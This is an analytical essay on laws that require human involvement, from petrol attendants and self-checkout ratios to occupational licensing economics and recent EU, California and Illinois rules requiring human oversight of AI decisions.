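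The debate in Oregon was mostly about jobs. "We're not in the business of jobs destruction," said the chair of the committee that considered the bill, explaining why half the pumps had to stay staffed. OPB's *Self-serve gas will be legal in Oregon when governor signs bill* (2023) reports that nine of the 17 Democrats in the state senate still opposed the bill over jobs, although a poll had found 63% of people in favour of self-service. Station owners said they could not find enough attendants. East Oregonian's *Q&A* describes drivers stranded in remote towns because the only station had closed for the night. In those towns, the requirement reduced the supply of petrol without creating a job. There are no good estimates of how many attendants lost work after 2023, and the rule that half the pumps stay staffed would have limited job losses anyway.

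Some disabled and elderly drivers need help, but a station could provide it with one employee who comes when called. Drivers in the 48 states that allow self-service have long filled their own tanks without a notable number of accidents.

### Rhode Island's supermarket checkouts

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026), enacted in June, will apply a similar idea to self-checkouts from 1 January 2027. Between 8 am and 8 pm, a grocery store must have at least one staffed checkout open for every three self-checkouts in use. Anyone who monitors the self-checkouts must have no other duties at the time. The ratio does not apply during declared emergencies or severe weather alerts, and the law covers only businesses that earn most of their income from groceries.

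A store with six self-checkouts running and one cashier must therefore open a second staffed lane or switch off three machines. If it switches them off, customers wait longer and nobody gains a job. Staffing a second lane for 12 hours at $20 an hour costs $240 a day. After a written warning, the fine is four hours' pay for each day of violation, or $80 at the same wage, capped at $500. Paying the fine costs less than staffing the lane, but a store still in breach 30 days after receiving notice also breaks the state's consumer-protection law.

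The governor held the ceremonial signing at the offices of the grocery workers' union. UFCW (2026), the union's national body, says its members often have to watch too many self-checkouts at once. That is a fair complaint about working conditions, but a limit on machines per monitor would address it more directly than the ratio, which concerns staffed lanes. Long Beach, California, sets such a limit at three machines per employee, according to the employment law firm Littler. Staffed lanes also help people who find the machines difficult, although one open lane would often be enough for them.

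The law is milder than earlier proposals. Legal Newsline reports that a 2023 bill would have required one staffed lane for each self-checkout and allowed no more than eight machines. The safety case for the law is weak, since a mistake at a checkout rarely harms a third party.

### Driverless taxis and lorries

Requiring a person aboard a driverless vehicle could prevent deaths or cause them, depending on how well the vehicle drives itself. The United States has no general federal law requiring one, so the rules differ by state. Texas allows driverless freight runs, and the company Aurora began them between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. New York has allowed tests only with a licensed driver at the wheel. Its governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed letting driverless taxis operate outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature.

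The Teamsters, a union that represents lorry and delivery drivers, have led the campaign for human operators. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person in heavy driverless lorries, but the governor vetoed both. A 2025 bill would have required one in driverless vehicles that deliver goods to homes and businesses. In Boston, city councillors proposed in 2025 requiring a human safety operator in every commercial driverless vehicle. Technology companies oppose such rules, and a bill introduced in Congress that year would let driverless lorries cross state lines without anyone aboard. Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026) point out in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* that India's Motor Vehicles Act already has a similar effect to a human-operator rule, because it requires a driver to keep "effective control".

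Some companies have used attendants without any legal requirement. Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat within weeks of its launch because the lorry's manufacturer asked for one. Tesla started its Austin taxi service in June 2025 with an employee in each car. Waymo, the Google sister company with the longest record, carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Companies seem willing to pay for an attendant until they are confident in a system. Their judgment is useful evidence, but they do not bear all the harm when a crash injures a pedestrian.

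Waymo's cars have a good crash record. By September 2025 they had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury. These are the company's own figures, but the gap is too large for modest errors in the comparison to explain. Most of the driving was in warm cities, so the record is weaker evidence about driving in snow. The distance is also too short to show much about deaths. There are about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven in America, and it would take some 250 million miles without a death to show with reasonable confidence that a system does better.

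Evidence that one driverless system is safe does not show that another is. In 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit. Waymo itself had to correct its software in 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses.

Having an attendant does not guarantee safety either. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, was looking at a phone. Staying alert is hard when the machine almost never needs help, so an attendant probably helps most in the early stages, when they have to intervene often.

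Requiring an attendant also removes much of the economic reason for automation. In a taxi that makes two trips an hour, an attendant paid $25 an hour adds $12.50 to the cost of each trip. Drivers account for around 40% of the cost of running an American lorry, and federal rules let them drive for only 11 hours before a ten-hour rest. If the attendant must be fit to take over, the lorry has to stop when the attendant rests, even though it could keep going.

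Requiring an attendant leads to more deaths when this expense keeps safer vehicles off the road. The United States has nearly 40,000 road deaths a year. If driverless cars took over a tenth of all driving and had half the death rate of the drivers they replaced, they would prevent almost 2,000 deaths a year. If the rule delayed this by a year, attendants would have to prevent as many deaths to make up for the delay. They are unlikely to come close when the system already has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

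Lorries are different. Aurora's lorries had driven only about 100,000 miles with nobody at the wheel by October 2025, while large American lorries are involved in a fatal crash roughly once every 60 million miles. A clean record over so short a distance shows almost nothing about deaths. Because a fully loaded lorry can weigh 80,000 pounds, requiring an attendant is a reasonable precaution for a new lorry system, provided the law specifies how much safe driving would end the requirement.

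## Why the rules are adopted and seldom repealed

Laws that require a human step usually outlast the conditions that led to them. Carollo and colleagues found that American states permanently repealed fewer than 5% of the occupational rules they adopted between 1870 and 2020. Legislatures voted directly for only a fraction of those repeals, and the rest came from courts or built-in expiry dates. Many of the repeals came after the trade had almost vanished, as with horseshoers, ore assayers and watchmakers.

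These rules typically originate after someone is harmed or a cheaper competitor arrives. An organised profession then asks for a rule, legislators agree, and the rule stays in force after the original reason for it has weakened.

### A harm or a new competitor appears

Supporters of a rule often base their public case on an injury it might have prevented. Conversable Economist points out that every job produces a few such cases, while the harm a rule does is harder to see. Nobody can name the customer who went without a service or the worker who never entered the trade.

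Real risks influence which jobs states regulate. Carollo and colleagues find that a state is 7 percentage points more likely to regulate an occupation that scores one standard deviation higher on the seriousness of errors. More complex work has the same effect, and closer contact with customers adds 9 points. Because licensed workers might exaggerate how risky their jobs are, they predicted the scores from written descriptions of the tasks. However, the scores measure how much harm a bad worker could do, and a licence may prevent only a little of that harm.

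Rules can also protect an industry from competition. In the early 1930s, when lorries were starting to take freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station. If it served two or more, and so competed with the trains, the limit was 7,000 pounds. The Chicago economist George Stigler compared weight limits across the states in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He found looser limits where the average rail journey was longer, since lorries threatened long journeys less. Limits were also looser where the roads were better, so protecting the highways probably played a part.

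Carollo and colleagues used European immigration before 1940 to test how competition affects licensing. Immigrants may have chosen states for reasons that also affected the law, so comparing states directly would mislead. The researchers therefore predicted how many immigrants would enter each occupation in each state, using the number of arrivals from each country, where earlier migrants from that country had settled, and what work they did in other states. One extra predicted immigrant per native-born worker over five years raised the chance of regulation by 11% and of a licence by 13%.

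An inflow that large would equal the occupation's entire native-born workforce. If the effect is proportional, one newcomer for every ten workers would raise the chance by only about 1%. Still, the rules seem to have kept some immigrants out, because the predictions matched the actual growth in immigrant workers less well once a state had regulated the occupation. Many of the early laws required American citizenship or knowledge of English.

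### The profession asks for a rule

Stigler argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry could ask the government for money instead, but a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then share it. Control over entry keeps them out, so Stigler expected every occupation with enough political power to seek such control.

The people who pay for such a rule rarely fight it, because each of them loses so little. In the worked market example, the shortage of reviewers gives each of the 100 licence holders $6,848 a day, or about $1.7 million in a year of 250 working days. A buyer pays $214 more per case than under free entry. Someone who needs one case reviewed every five years loses about $43 a year, less than they would lose by taking a day off work to testify against the rule. The reviewers are also few enough to organise easily, a point Stigler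 took from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021).

This reasoning implies that a profession will have more trouble getting licensing adopted when its customers are organised. Stigler found that states with more livestock per rural resident licensed vets later, which fits this prediction. His broader test gave weak results. It used the size of an occupation and its concentration in cities to explain when each state began regulating it. Across 11 occupations, these two factors explained between 1% and 33% of the variation in timing, and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

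Carollo and colleagues have much better evidence, based on the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations, including doctors, lawyers, nurses and estate agents. Within five years of an association's founding, the probability that the state regulated the occupation rose by over 20 percentage points, compared with states that had no association yet. The two groups of states had not been diverging before the associations were founded. National associations had no such direct effect, probably because the states passed these laws.

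Some of the 20 points may reflect why people founded the associations. A Maryland nurse wrote in 1906 that state registration had been the main early work of all the state nursing societies, and that 12 of the 21 had already obtained it. If nurses organised to get a law, the estimate measures the effect of a campaign more than that of having an association. The civil engineers fit this interpretation. Their national society at first opposed licensing and worked to defeat bills in several states, and the founding of their state associations had no effect on regulation.

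### Legislators agree

Economists call the alliance behind many of these laws "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported legal limits on alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they made bootlegging more profitable. In licensing, people worried about bad service argue for the rules in public, and workers already in the trade gain from the reduced competition. Often the same person has both motives. A train conductor may sincerely believe that a second crew member saves lives and also want to keep the job.

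Carollo and colleagues model a legislator who values both political contributions and public welfare. If ψ (psi) is the weight on public welfare, the interests of people without an association have a weight of ψ and those of people with one have a weight of 1 + ψ. Organised workers therefore count twice as much as everyone else when ψ is 1, but only 11% more when ψ is 9.

Even a politician who cared only about contributions would adopt more rules in risky occupations. If customers value a licence, they will pay more for the service, so the profession gains from higher demand as well as reduced competition and will lobby harder. The finding that states license risky work first therefore suggests that the profession's interest and the public's often coincide, but it does not prove that legislators were trying to protect the public.

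They differ over how strict the rule should be. In the model, the standard ends up too high when the association's members can meet it more cheaply than the average worker. Members usually can, because most licensing laws exempt people already in the trade from at least some of the new requirements. An established practitioner can therefore vote for two extra years of training without having to do them.

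Carollo and colleagues quote a story from 1952, possibly invented, about a governor who asked a trade's representatives whether they wanted to protect the public or create a monopoly. Their spokesman answered, "Governor, we're interested in a little of each," and the data support him. Stigler's version is too absolute, and his successor Sam Peltzman has offered a milder one, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Peltzman accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still restrict competition. For example, a large company can afford drug testing requirements much more easily than a small one.

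Some of the push for regulation comes from outside the professions. States copy their neighbours. Between 1980 and 2020, an unregulated occupation had about a 1% chance each year of coming under regulation in a given state, and the chance was 1.5 percentage points higher if all the neighbouring states already regulated it than if none did. The federal government also required states to license some large occupations, including commercial drivers and nursing assistants in long-term care. In this later period, party control of a state predicted new rules better than the size of the occupation did.

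A mild rule often leads to a stricter one. States eventually replaced more than half of their certification and registration rules with licences. Before 1940, having a state register raised the yearly chance that an occupation would be licensed by 2 percentage points, from a base of about 1.5%. A state that already keeps a list of practitioners has paid part of the cost of setting up a licensing system, and an association can easily recruit the people on the list.

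### Who sits on the boards

Licensing laws usually leave the details to a board, which sets entry requirements, interprets the law and disciplines licence holders. The United States has more than 1,700 such boards. Cato Institute's *The Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards* reports that active licence holders must by law make up a majority on about 85% of them. Some boards also have seats for members of the public, but these are usually a small minority and can stay empty for years, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Choosing the Gatekeepers*. Both organisations campaign against licensing, but a board's required make-up is easy to check in the statute.

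The law professor Rebecca Allensworth studied all 1,790 of these licensing boards for *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017), and then attended dozens of board meetings in Tennessee for her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025). Most board members are volunteers who spend a few days a quarter on the work. They know their own trade well but have little training in regulation.

In the Hoover Institution interview *The Licensing Racket, And How To Fix It* (2026), Allensworth says board members told her that licences for auctioneers and alarm installers existed to prevent fraud. Yet when customers alleged fraud, the boards tended to dismiss the complaint as a business dispute. After reading a year of disciplinary decisions, she found that some boards were ten times as likely to act on complaints of unlicensed work, which usually came from licence holders. Part of that gap may arise because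 a missing licence is easier to prove than fraud, but a tenfold difference suggests that customers were not these boards' main concern.

Boards also raise the requirements over time. One board that Allensworth watched required drug and alcohol counsellors to complete about 1,500 hours of supervised therapy in the 1990s. It later raised this to 3,000 hours and then to 6,000, which is about three years of full-time work. Entry can also become harder without any decision, if training places don't keep up with demand. Conversable Economist quotes figures showing that between 1980 and 2025 the US population grew by 50% and the population over 64 by 140%, but first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by only 34%. These figures overstate the shortfall because they leave out osteopathic schools, whose graduates may also practise as doctors.

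Money explains only part of this behaviour. Allensworth says board members talked mostly about the status of their profession. The medical board also repeatedly let doctors keep practising after serious misconduct, whereas a group interested only in reducing competition would have expelled them. Members argued that removing a doctor would waste expensive training and leave patients without care, but they gave little weight to access to care when they discussed admitting new people. Allensworth still supports licensing for work that needs expert judgment, such as diagnosing cancer or defending someone accused of murder, but she objects to letting the profession run the licensing.

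Licensing boards can stretch an old rule to cover new technology. Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025) relates an account of a Tennessee programmer who sold schools and hospitals software that recognised the faces of people they wanted to keep out. The alarm installers' board decided that he was installing alarm systems and needed a licence. Getting one would have taken months, and he said the delay effectively ended his business because competitors caught up. Tennessee has since repealed the licensing requirement for alarm installers, but too late to help him.

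The main legal check on such boards comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Six of that board's eight members had to be practising dentists. State law did not mention teeth whitening, but dentists complained that other people were offering it for less. The board then sent non-dentists at least 47 letters ordering them to stop, often warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, and they stopped offering the service.

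The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, challenged the board, and the board replied that competition law does not apply to a state agency. The court ruled by six votes to three that a board controlled by people active in the trade is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. Someone outside the trade must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto them. States can still reserve teeth whitening for dentists, but they have to take political responsibility for the restriction. A board of dentists now risks a competition case if it imposes the restriction alone.

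### The transitional gains trap

Repeal can be difficult even when nobody in the trade still earns unusual profits. Tullock (1975) explained why in *The Transitional Gains Trap*. A protective rule enriches the people already in the trade when it begins. Later entrants have to pay for the advantage up front, so they do no better than they would elsewhere, but they would still lose heavily if the rule ended.

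Suppose a rule adds $20,000 a year to the profit of a licensed practice, and buyers expect a return of 5%. The first owner can then sell the practice for $400,000 more than it would fetch without the rule. The buyer earns $20,000 a year on that extra $400,000, which is an ordinary return. If the state repeals the rule, the buyer loses the $400,000, even though the windfall went to the first owner, who may have retired years ago.

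Many licences are not for sale, but people pay for them through training. If a licence raises someone's pay by $10,000 a year for 30 years, it is worth about $154,000 at the start of a career, at a 5% discount rate. A newcomer who spends that much on tuition and lost earnings only breaks even. If repeal ends the extra pay five years later, the newcomer loses about $141,000. Society also loses more than it does when a practice is sold, because a sale only moves money from the buyer to the seller, while unnecessary training uses up the time of students and teachers.

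Tullock makes a similar argument about degrees in *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (1986). The first graduates of South Carolina's state university gained because few people had a degree, and the gain disappeared as more people enrolled.

Taxi permits show most clearly why such rules are hard to repeal, because the permits have a market price. A New York medallion, the permit to run a yellow cab, once sold for $1.26 million, according to the Manhattan Institute. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, argued that the city could no longer deregulate because drivers had put their savings into medallions. A gradual phase-out would not help much, since few people would buy a permit certain to lose value. Kay admired a Dublin scheme that gave existing operators new licences they could sell to newcomers, and concluded that the damage from restrictive licensing was irreversible.

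That conclusion was too strong. An Irish court had struck down the Dublin scheme in 2000, and the government then opened the trade to anyone who qualified. In New York, the medallion law stayed in place, but Uber and similar services entered under different rules, and medallion prices fell by more than 80% within several years. Many owner-drivers could not repay the loans they had taken out to buy medallions, which is the loss Tullock described. The trap makes politicians reluctant to repeal a rule, but it does not stop courts from striking the rule down or competitors from getting around it.

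Compensation could in principle also free politicians to repeal the rules. In the worked market example, opening review to everyone competent would save buyers about $1.14 million a day and cost the existing reviewers $684,800. Buyers could repay the reviewers in full and still be $457,960 a day better off. But the buyers are too scattered to make the offer, so taxpayers would probably have to pay, and few politicians would want to defend large payments to well-paid professionals. The 1963 railway award avoided this problem by letting most long-serving firemen keep their jobs until they retired.

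### Liability and insurance

People may keep a human step long after the law stops requiring it. For instance, some employers of nurse practitioners still insist on an agreement with a doctor in states that no longer require one.

Fear of lawsuits is one likely explanation. When a patient sues for negligence, the court asks what a reasonably careful provider would have done, and common practice is important evidence. As long as most clinics have a doctor sign off, a clinic that has stopped will have to justify its decision after an accident, even if the doctor would have missed the problem too. A doctor's agreement that costs a clinic $12,000 a year saves money if it lowers the yearly chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit by more than 1.2 percentage points, even if it makes no patient safer.

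Insurance can reinforce the habit. Insurers set prices from past claims, and a practice that nobody has tried has none. An insurer may charge more for work without the human step, or refuse to cover it. Few clinics then drop the step, so the claims record that might reassure the insurer builds up slowly. In the nursing association's surveys, few nurse practitioners gave insurers as a reason for keeping an agreement, which suggests insurance is a smaller cause than employers' own policies. But employers may be following their insurers' advice, and nurses might not know.

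When a professional signs the work, an injured customer also knows whom to sue. Allensworth told Marketplace that when ChatGPT writes a contract, it is hard to know whether to pursue the person who typed the request or its maker, OpenAI, for practising law without a licence. A customer harmed by a faulty contract could face a similar difficulty. A lawyer who signs the contract is a named person with a licence to lose and, usually, insurance. Some clients would voluntarily pay for that guarantee, which would be worth having even if the lawyer never improved the contract.

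Liability can also give organisations a reason to remove a human step. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Allensworth expects it will soon be malpractice for a lawyer to be unable to use AI tools. If software becomes clearly more accurate than the person checking it, a hospital that lets a doctor overrule the software may be harder to defend in court than one that does not.

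## How human-review rules are being extended to AI

Liability may eventually lead organisations to drop human checks, but legislatures are adding new ones. Even when an AI system does a job well, the law can still require a person to be involved. Older licensing laws, most of which don't mention AI, reserve certain acts for licence holders. Newer laws let AI do the work but require a person to supervise it, confirm the result or hear a complaint.

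### Acts that older laws already reserve

Every US state bans the practice of law without a licence. Definitions vary, but a company may usually explain what the law says. Applying the law to a particular customer's problem tends to count as legal practice. Software cannot get a licence because applicants must pass a character check as well as an exam, so the company that sells the software takes the risk. In California, practising law without a licence can lead to a year in jail. In 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have AI coach a defendant through an earpiece in traffic court. Its founder said he dropped the plan after state bar officials warned him of prosecution.

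Courts applied these bans to software long before today's chatbots. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that the seller of a bankruptcy program had practised law in California, partly because the program chose which possessions its users should try to protect from creditors and which laws to cite. Selling blank forms would have been legal. A more capable program makes more of these choices for its users, so it is more likely to break the ban.

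An AI company can't easily get around the ban by hiring lawyers to approve the AI's work, since most states forbid non-lawyers to own a law firm or share its fees. Arizona dropped that rule in 2021. A legislature can narrow the ban. In 1999, a federal court stopped the sale in Texas of a program for writing wills and other documents, and the state quickly exempted software that carries a clear warning that it is no substitute for a lawyer.

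In the North Carolina drone case, a photographer named Michael Jones sold aerial images that software had stitched together into maps. He had told customers that the maps could not replace a proper survey, but in 2019 the state's surveying board told him that he needed a surveyor's licence, which takes years to earn. Jones stopped and sued, arguing that a map is information and that requiring a licence therefore restricted free speech. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2024, reasoning that it regulated professional conduct and that the state had good reason to protect people from inaccurate maps. AI companies could make Jones's argument about almost anything their systems produce, so the ruling weakens their position, although it binds federal courts in only five states.

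Other laws let AI do the work but stop anyone from relying on it officially. In an audit, software can examine every transaction, whereas human auditors usually test a sample. But a company listed in the United States must file accounts that a registered accounting firm has audited, and an AI system cannot sign the audit opinion. Indian law similarly requires a person to sign off on statutory audits, though Ravindran and colleagues describe AI tools that read invoices, reconcile bank statements and prepare tax returns for accountants there.

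Pharmacists likewise need a licensed prescriber's order before they dispense a prescription drug, however good the AI's advice on the drug and dose. Utah began testing an exception for some renewals in 2026. Where the law requires an engineer's seal, a building department will refuse structural drawings without one. Most states also forbid engineers to seal drawings that someone else prepared outside their supervision, so an engineer there who receives a finished AI design can't just read it and stamp it.

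These rules are less harmful than an outright ban on selling the work. A developer can still compare options using unsealed designs and pay for a seal only on the design it builds. Jones's customers could not buy his maps even to see how a building site was progressing.

### Europe's limits on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The maximum fine for a breach is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

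Under official guidance, the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a company cannot avoid the rule by adding a token employee. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber had removed drivers by automated decision, because its staff had played little more than a symbolic part. The EU's Court of Justice ruled the same year that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, even if an employee of the lender formally makes the choice.

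The AI Act also requires human oversight before anyone complains. This duty covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, education and the courts. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override it, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign competent, trained staff with enough authority to oversee it. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

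These overseers must be able to step in, but they don't generally have to approve each decision. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, however, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, emphasises that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, putting a person between the system and the decision likewise does not make the system low-risk if that person can't actually overturn the output. However, a regulator can easily see whether a company has assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person would notice a bad output and reject it.

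The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that until then only contracts can settle whether a company's human oversight is real. A supplier could promise to pay its client if the oversight fails. If clients can prove only half of the failures, the promised sum must be twice the loss to compensate them on average. But Bauer expects courts in Austria and the United States to reduce such sums to the actual loss. If that is right, contracts are a weak substitute for the postponed rules, at least in those countries.

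### Insurance denials in the United States

American states have taken a narrower approach to health insurance, typically requiring a person to be involved only when the insurer refuses to pay. Rinehart counts seven states that passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in coverage or payment decisions, but he does not name them.

Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. The reviewer must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and must usually decide within five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases. A health plan that wilfully breaks the rule commits a crime. Arizona's law, passed in 2025 and in force since July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to review each such denial personally. The director must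 use independent judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

The rule covers only refusals, so AI can approve a request immediately, but a doctor must spend time on a refusal. Private Medicare plans refused about 6% of requests for advance approval in 2023, so the rule does not affect most requests. But if a review costs $50, an insurer saves money by approving a doubtful $40 test without one. As a result, patients get a little more care, some of it unnecessary, and premiums rise slightly.

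Before these laws, a doctor's involvement did not guarantee much of a review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would have taken 75,000 hours. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests. A 1.2-second review would be hard to defend under Arizona's wording, but neither state sets a minimum time.

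### California's laws on dismissals and lawyers

In 2026 California's legislature passed several bills that require people to check or control AI. The best known, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", forbids employers to discipline or dismiss someone by relying solely on an automated system. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output. According to CNBC, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), the reviewer must use other information, such as managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files. The employer must also give the worker written notice that it primarily used AI, along with the name of a person who can explain the decision.

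Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025. That bill also covered hiring and promotion, and HR Dive quotes his complaint that it placed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also wrote that it did not directly address misuse. The 2026 bill focuses on discipline and dismissal, which addresses part of his objection. He signed it on 30 September, and the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents it as a way to ensure that real people review automated employment decisions.

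The duties apply from 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). Workers can't sue under the law themselves. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that, of the session's AI and privacy bills, only a bill on children's chatbots created a new right to sue, and the rest leave enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general. A lot will also depend on how "primarily" is interpreted. An employer whose managers glance at an AI ranking and then dismiss the lowest-ranked workers might claim that the ranking was only one factor, and that it therefore owes them neither a review nor a notice.

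The review should cost little compared with the pay a worker loses through a wrong dismissal. If a manager whose time costs $60 an hour spends two hours on it, each dismissal costs $120 more. If a wrongly dismissed worker would lose $15,000 in pay before finding another job, the review covers its cost by preventing one wrong dismissal for every 125 dismissals reviewed. It may well prevent that many if the reviewer looks at evidence the system did not have, as the law requires.

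Another law, SB 574, covers lawyers who use generative AI. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* lists its main duties. Lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to AI, and they must take reasonable steps to verify its output, disclose its use in court filings and keep confidential information out of public AI systems. The law also covers arbitrators, the private judges parties hire to settle disputes. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Misusing AI Targeted by California Senate Bill* (2026) reports that the January draft barred arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI.

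The most demanding rule is that no court filing may contain a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally read and verified", according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*. An earlier draft said "the attorney" rather than "an attorney", so the change seems to let lawyers on the same case share the reading. Newsom also signed this law, and his announcement says it stops lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work" to AI. Courts could already punish careless lawyers. In 2025, a California appeals court fined one $10,000 over a brief in which ChatGPT had invented 21 of 23 quotations.

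Reading every case a brief cites takes far longer than having AI write the brief. At ten minutes each, 30 cases take a lawyer five hours, which costs $1,500 at $300 an hour. Software can confirm in seconds that a case exists and contains the quoted words, but the law still requires a lawyer to read it. Careful lawyers read the cases anyway, so the rule changes little for them. The extra cost falls mainly on clients with small claims, who might have preferred a cheaper brief that a lawyer had checked only with software.

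Newsom also signed AB 1979, which applies to health care providers, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that a provider may not let AI independently perform clinical functions that state law reserves for licence holders, or use AI to advise unlicensed staff on performing them. Clinicians must remain free to use their own judgment when AI recommends a diagnosis or treatment.

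AB 1979's ban on using AI to guide unlicensed staff may turn out to be its most expensive part. Without the ban, a clinic might pair AI with an assistant who has a few months' training and offer simple examinations for much less than a nurse practitioner or doctor could. The ban applies to any task reserved for a licensed profession, even if the assistant and AI together proved as accurate as the professional.

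Other laws from the session reserve whole jobs for people. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, reports that one bars the California State University from replacing its faculty with AI and another requires public school employees and contractors to be human.

### AI therapy in Illinois and California

Illinois restricts AI in therapy more tightly than California restricts it in dismissals or legal work. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, lets only licensed professionals provide therapy, which prevents companies from offering AI therapy directly. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes sessions. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions, and they must review and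 approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

The Act exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so a chatbot that offers to "help you think through a hard day" may be legal while the same chatbot advertised as a therapist is not. This distinction protects people from mistakenly believing they are in professional care, but it doesn't make the conversation any safer.

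California's SB 903 would have introduced similar limits. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses many of the state's therapists, the bill would have barred AI, without a licensed professional's review and approval, from making therapeutic decisions, talking with clients therapeutically, detecting mental states, screening patients and writing diagnoses or treatment plans. It would also have barred companies from offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots. As introduced, the bill carried penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to the Office of Sen. Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill.

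LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate by 40 votes to none and the Assembly by 74 to one, and that Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. It gives no reason for the veto. He may have thought AB 1979 was enough, since it already stops health care providers from letting AI perform licensed functions alone. But AB 1979 is aimed at providers, and SB 903 would also have covered companies that sell companion chatbots to the public.

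A therapist might check a treatment plan in ten minutes, but approving each AI reply in a conversation before the client saw it would take about as long as holding the session. A rule that allows AI conversation only with prior approval is therefore close to a ban.

Checking transcripts afterwards would take much less time than approving each message before it is sent. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of a therapy chatbot called Therabot, in which staff reviewed its messages after it had sent them. Symptoms among users with depression fell by about half on average. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so part of the improvement may have come simply from receiving attention. Still, the trial shows that reviewing messages afterwards is practical. Illinois law would not allow a therapist to offer the same service, however closely they monitored it.

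### How much labour each duty needs

These laws vary widely in what they require a person to do. Suppose a company has ten offices, each open 160 hours a month, and its AI makes 10,000 decisions a month in total. Suppose also that a fresh decision by a person takes 15 minutes, the AI refuses 6% of requests, 1% of all applicants appeal, and each appeal takes an hour.

| What the law demands | Example | Hours a month | Hours if decisions rise tenfold |
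|---|---|---|---|
| A person present at every site | Attendants in driverless vehicles | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| A person able to override | EU AI Act, Article 14 | 160 | 160 |
| A person who decides every case afresh | Doctors' prescriptions | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| A person who decides refusals afresh | Arizona's insurance law | 150 | 1,500 |
| A person to appeal to | EU data-protection rules | 100 | 1,000 |

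Deciding every case afresh takes 25 times as much labour as hearing appeals, and the hours grow with every decision. This is the bottleneck in the earlier file example. The cost of an attendant depends on the number of sites and their opening hours, so it matters most when each machine does little work, as with a single taxi.

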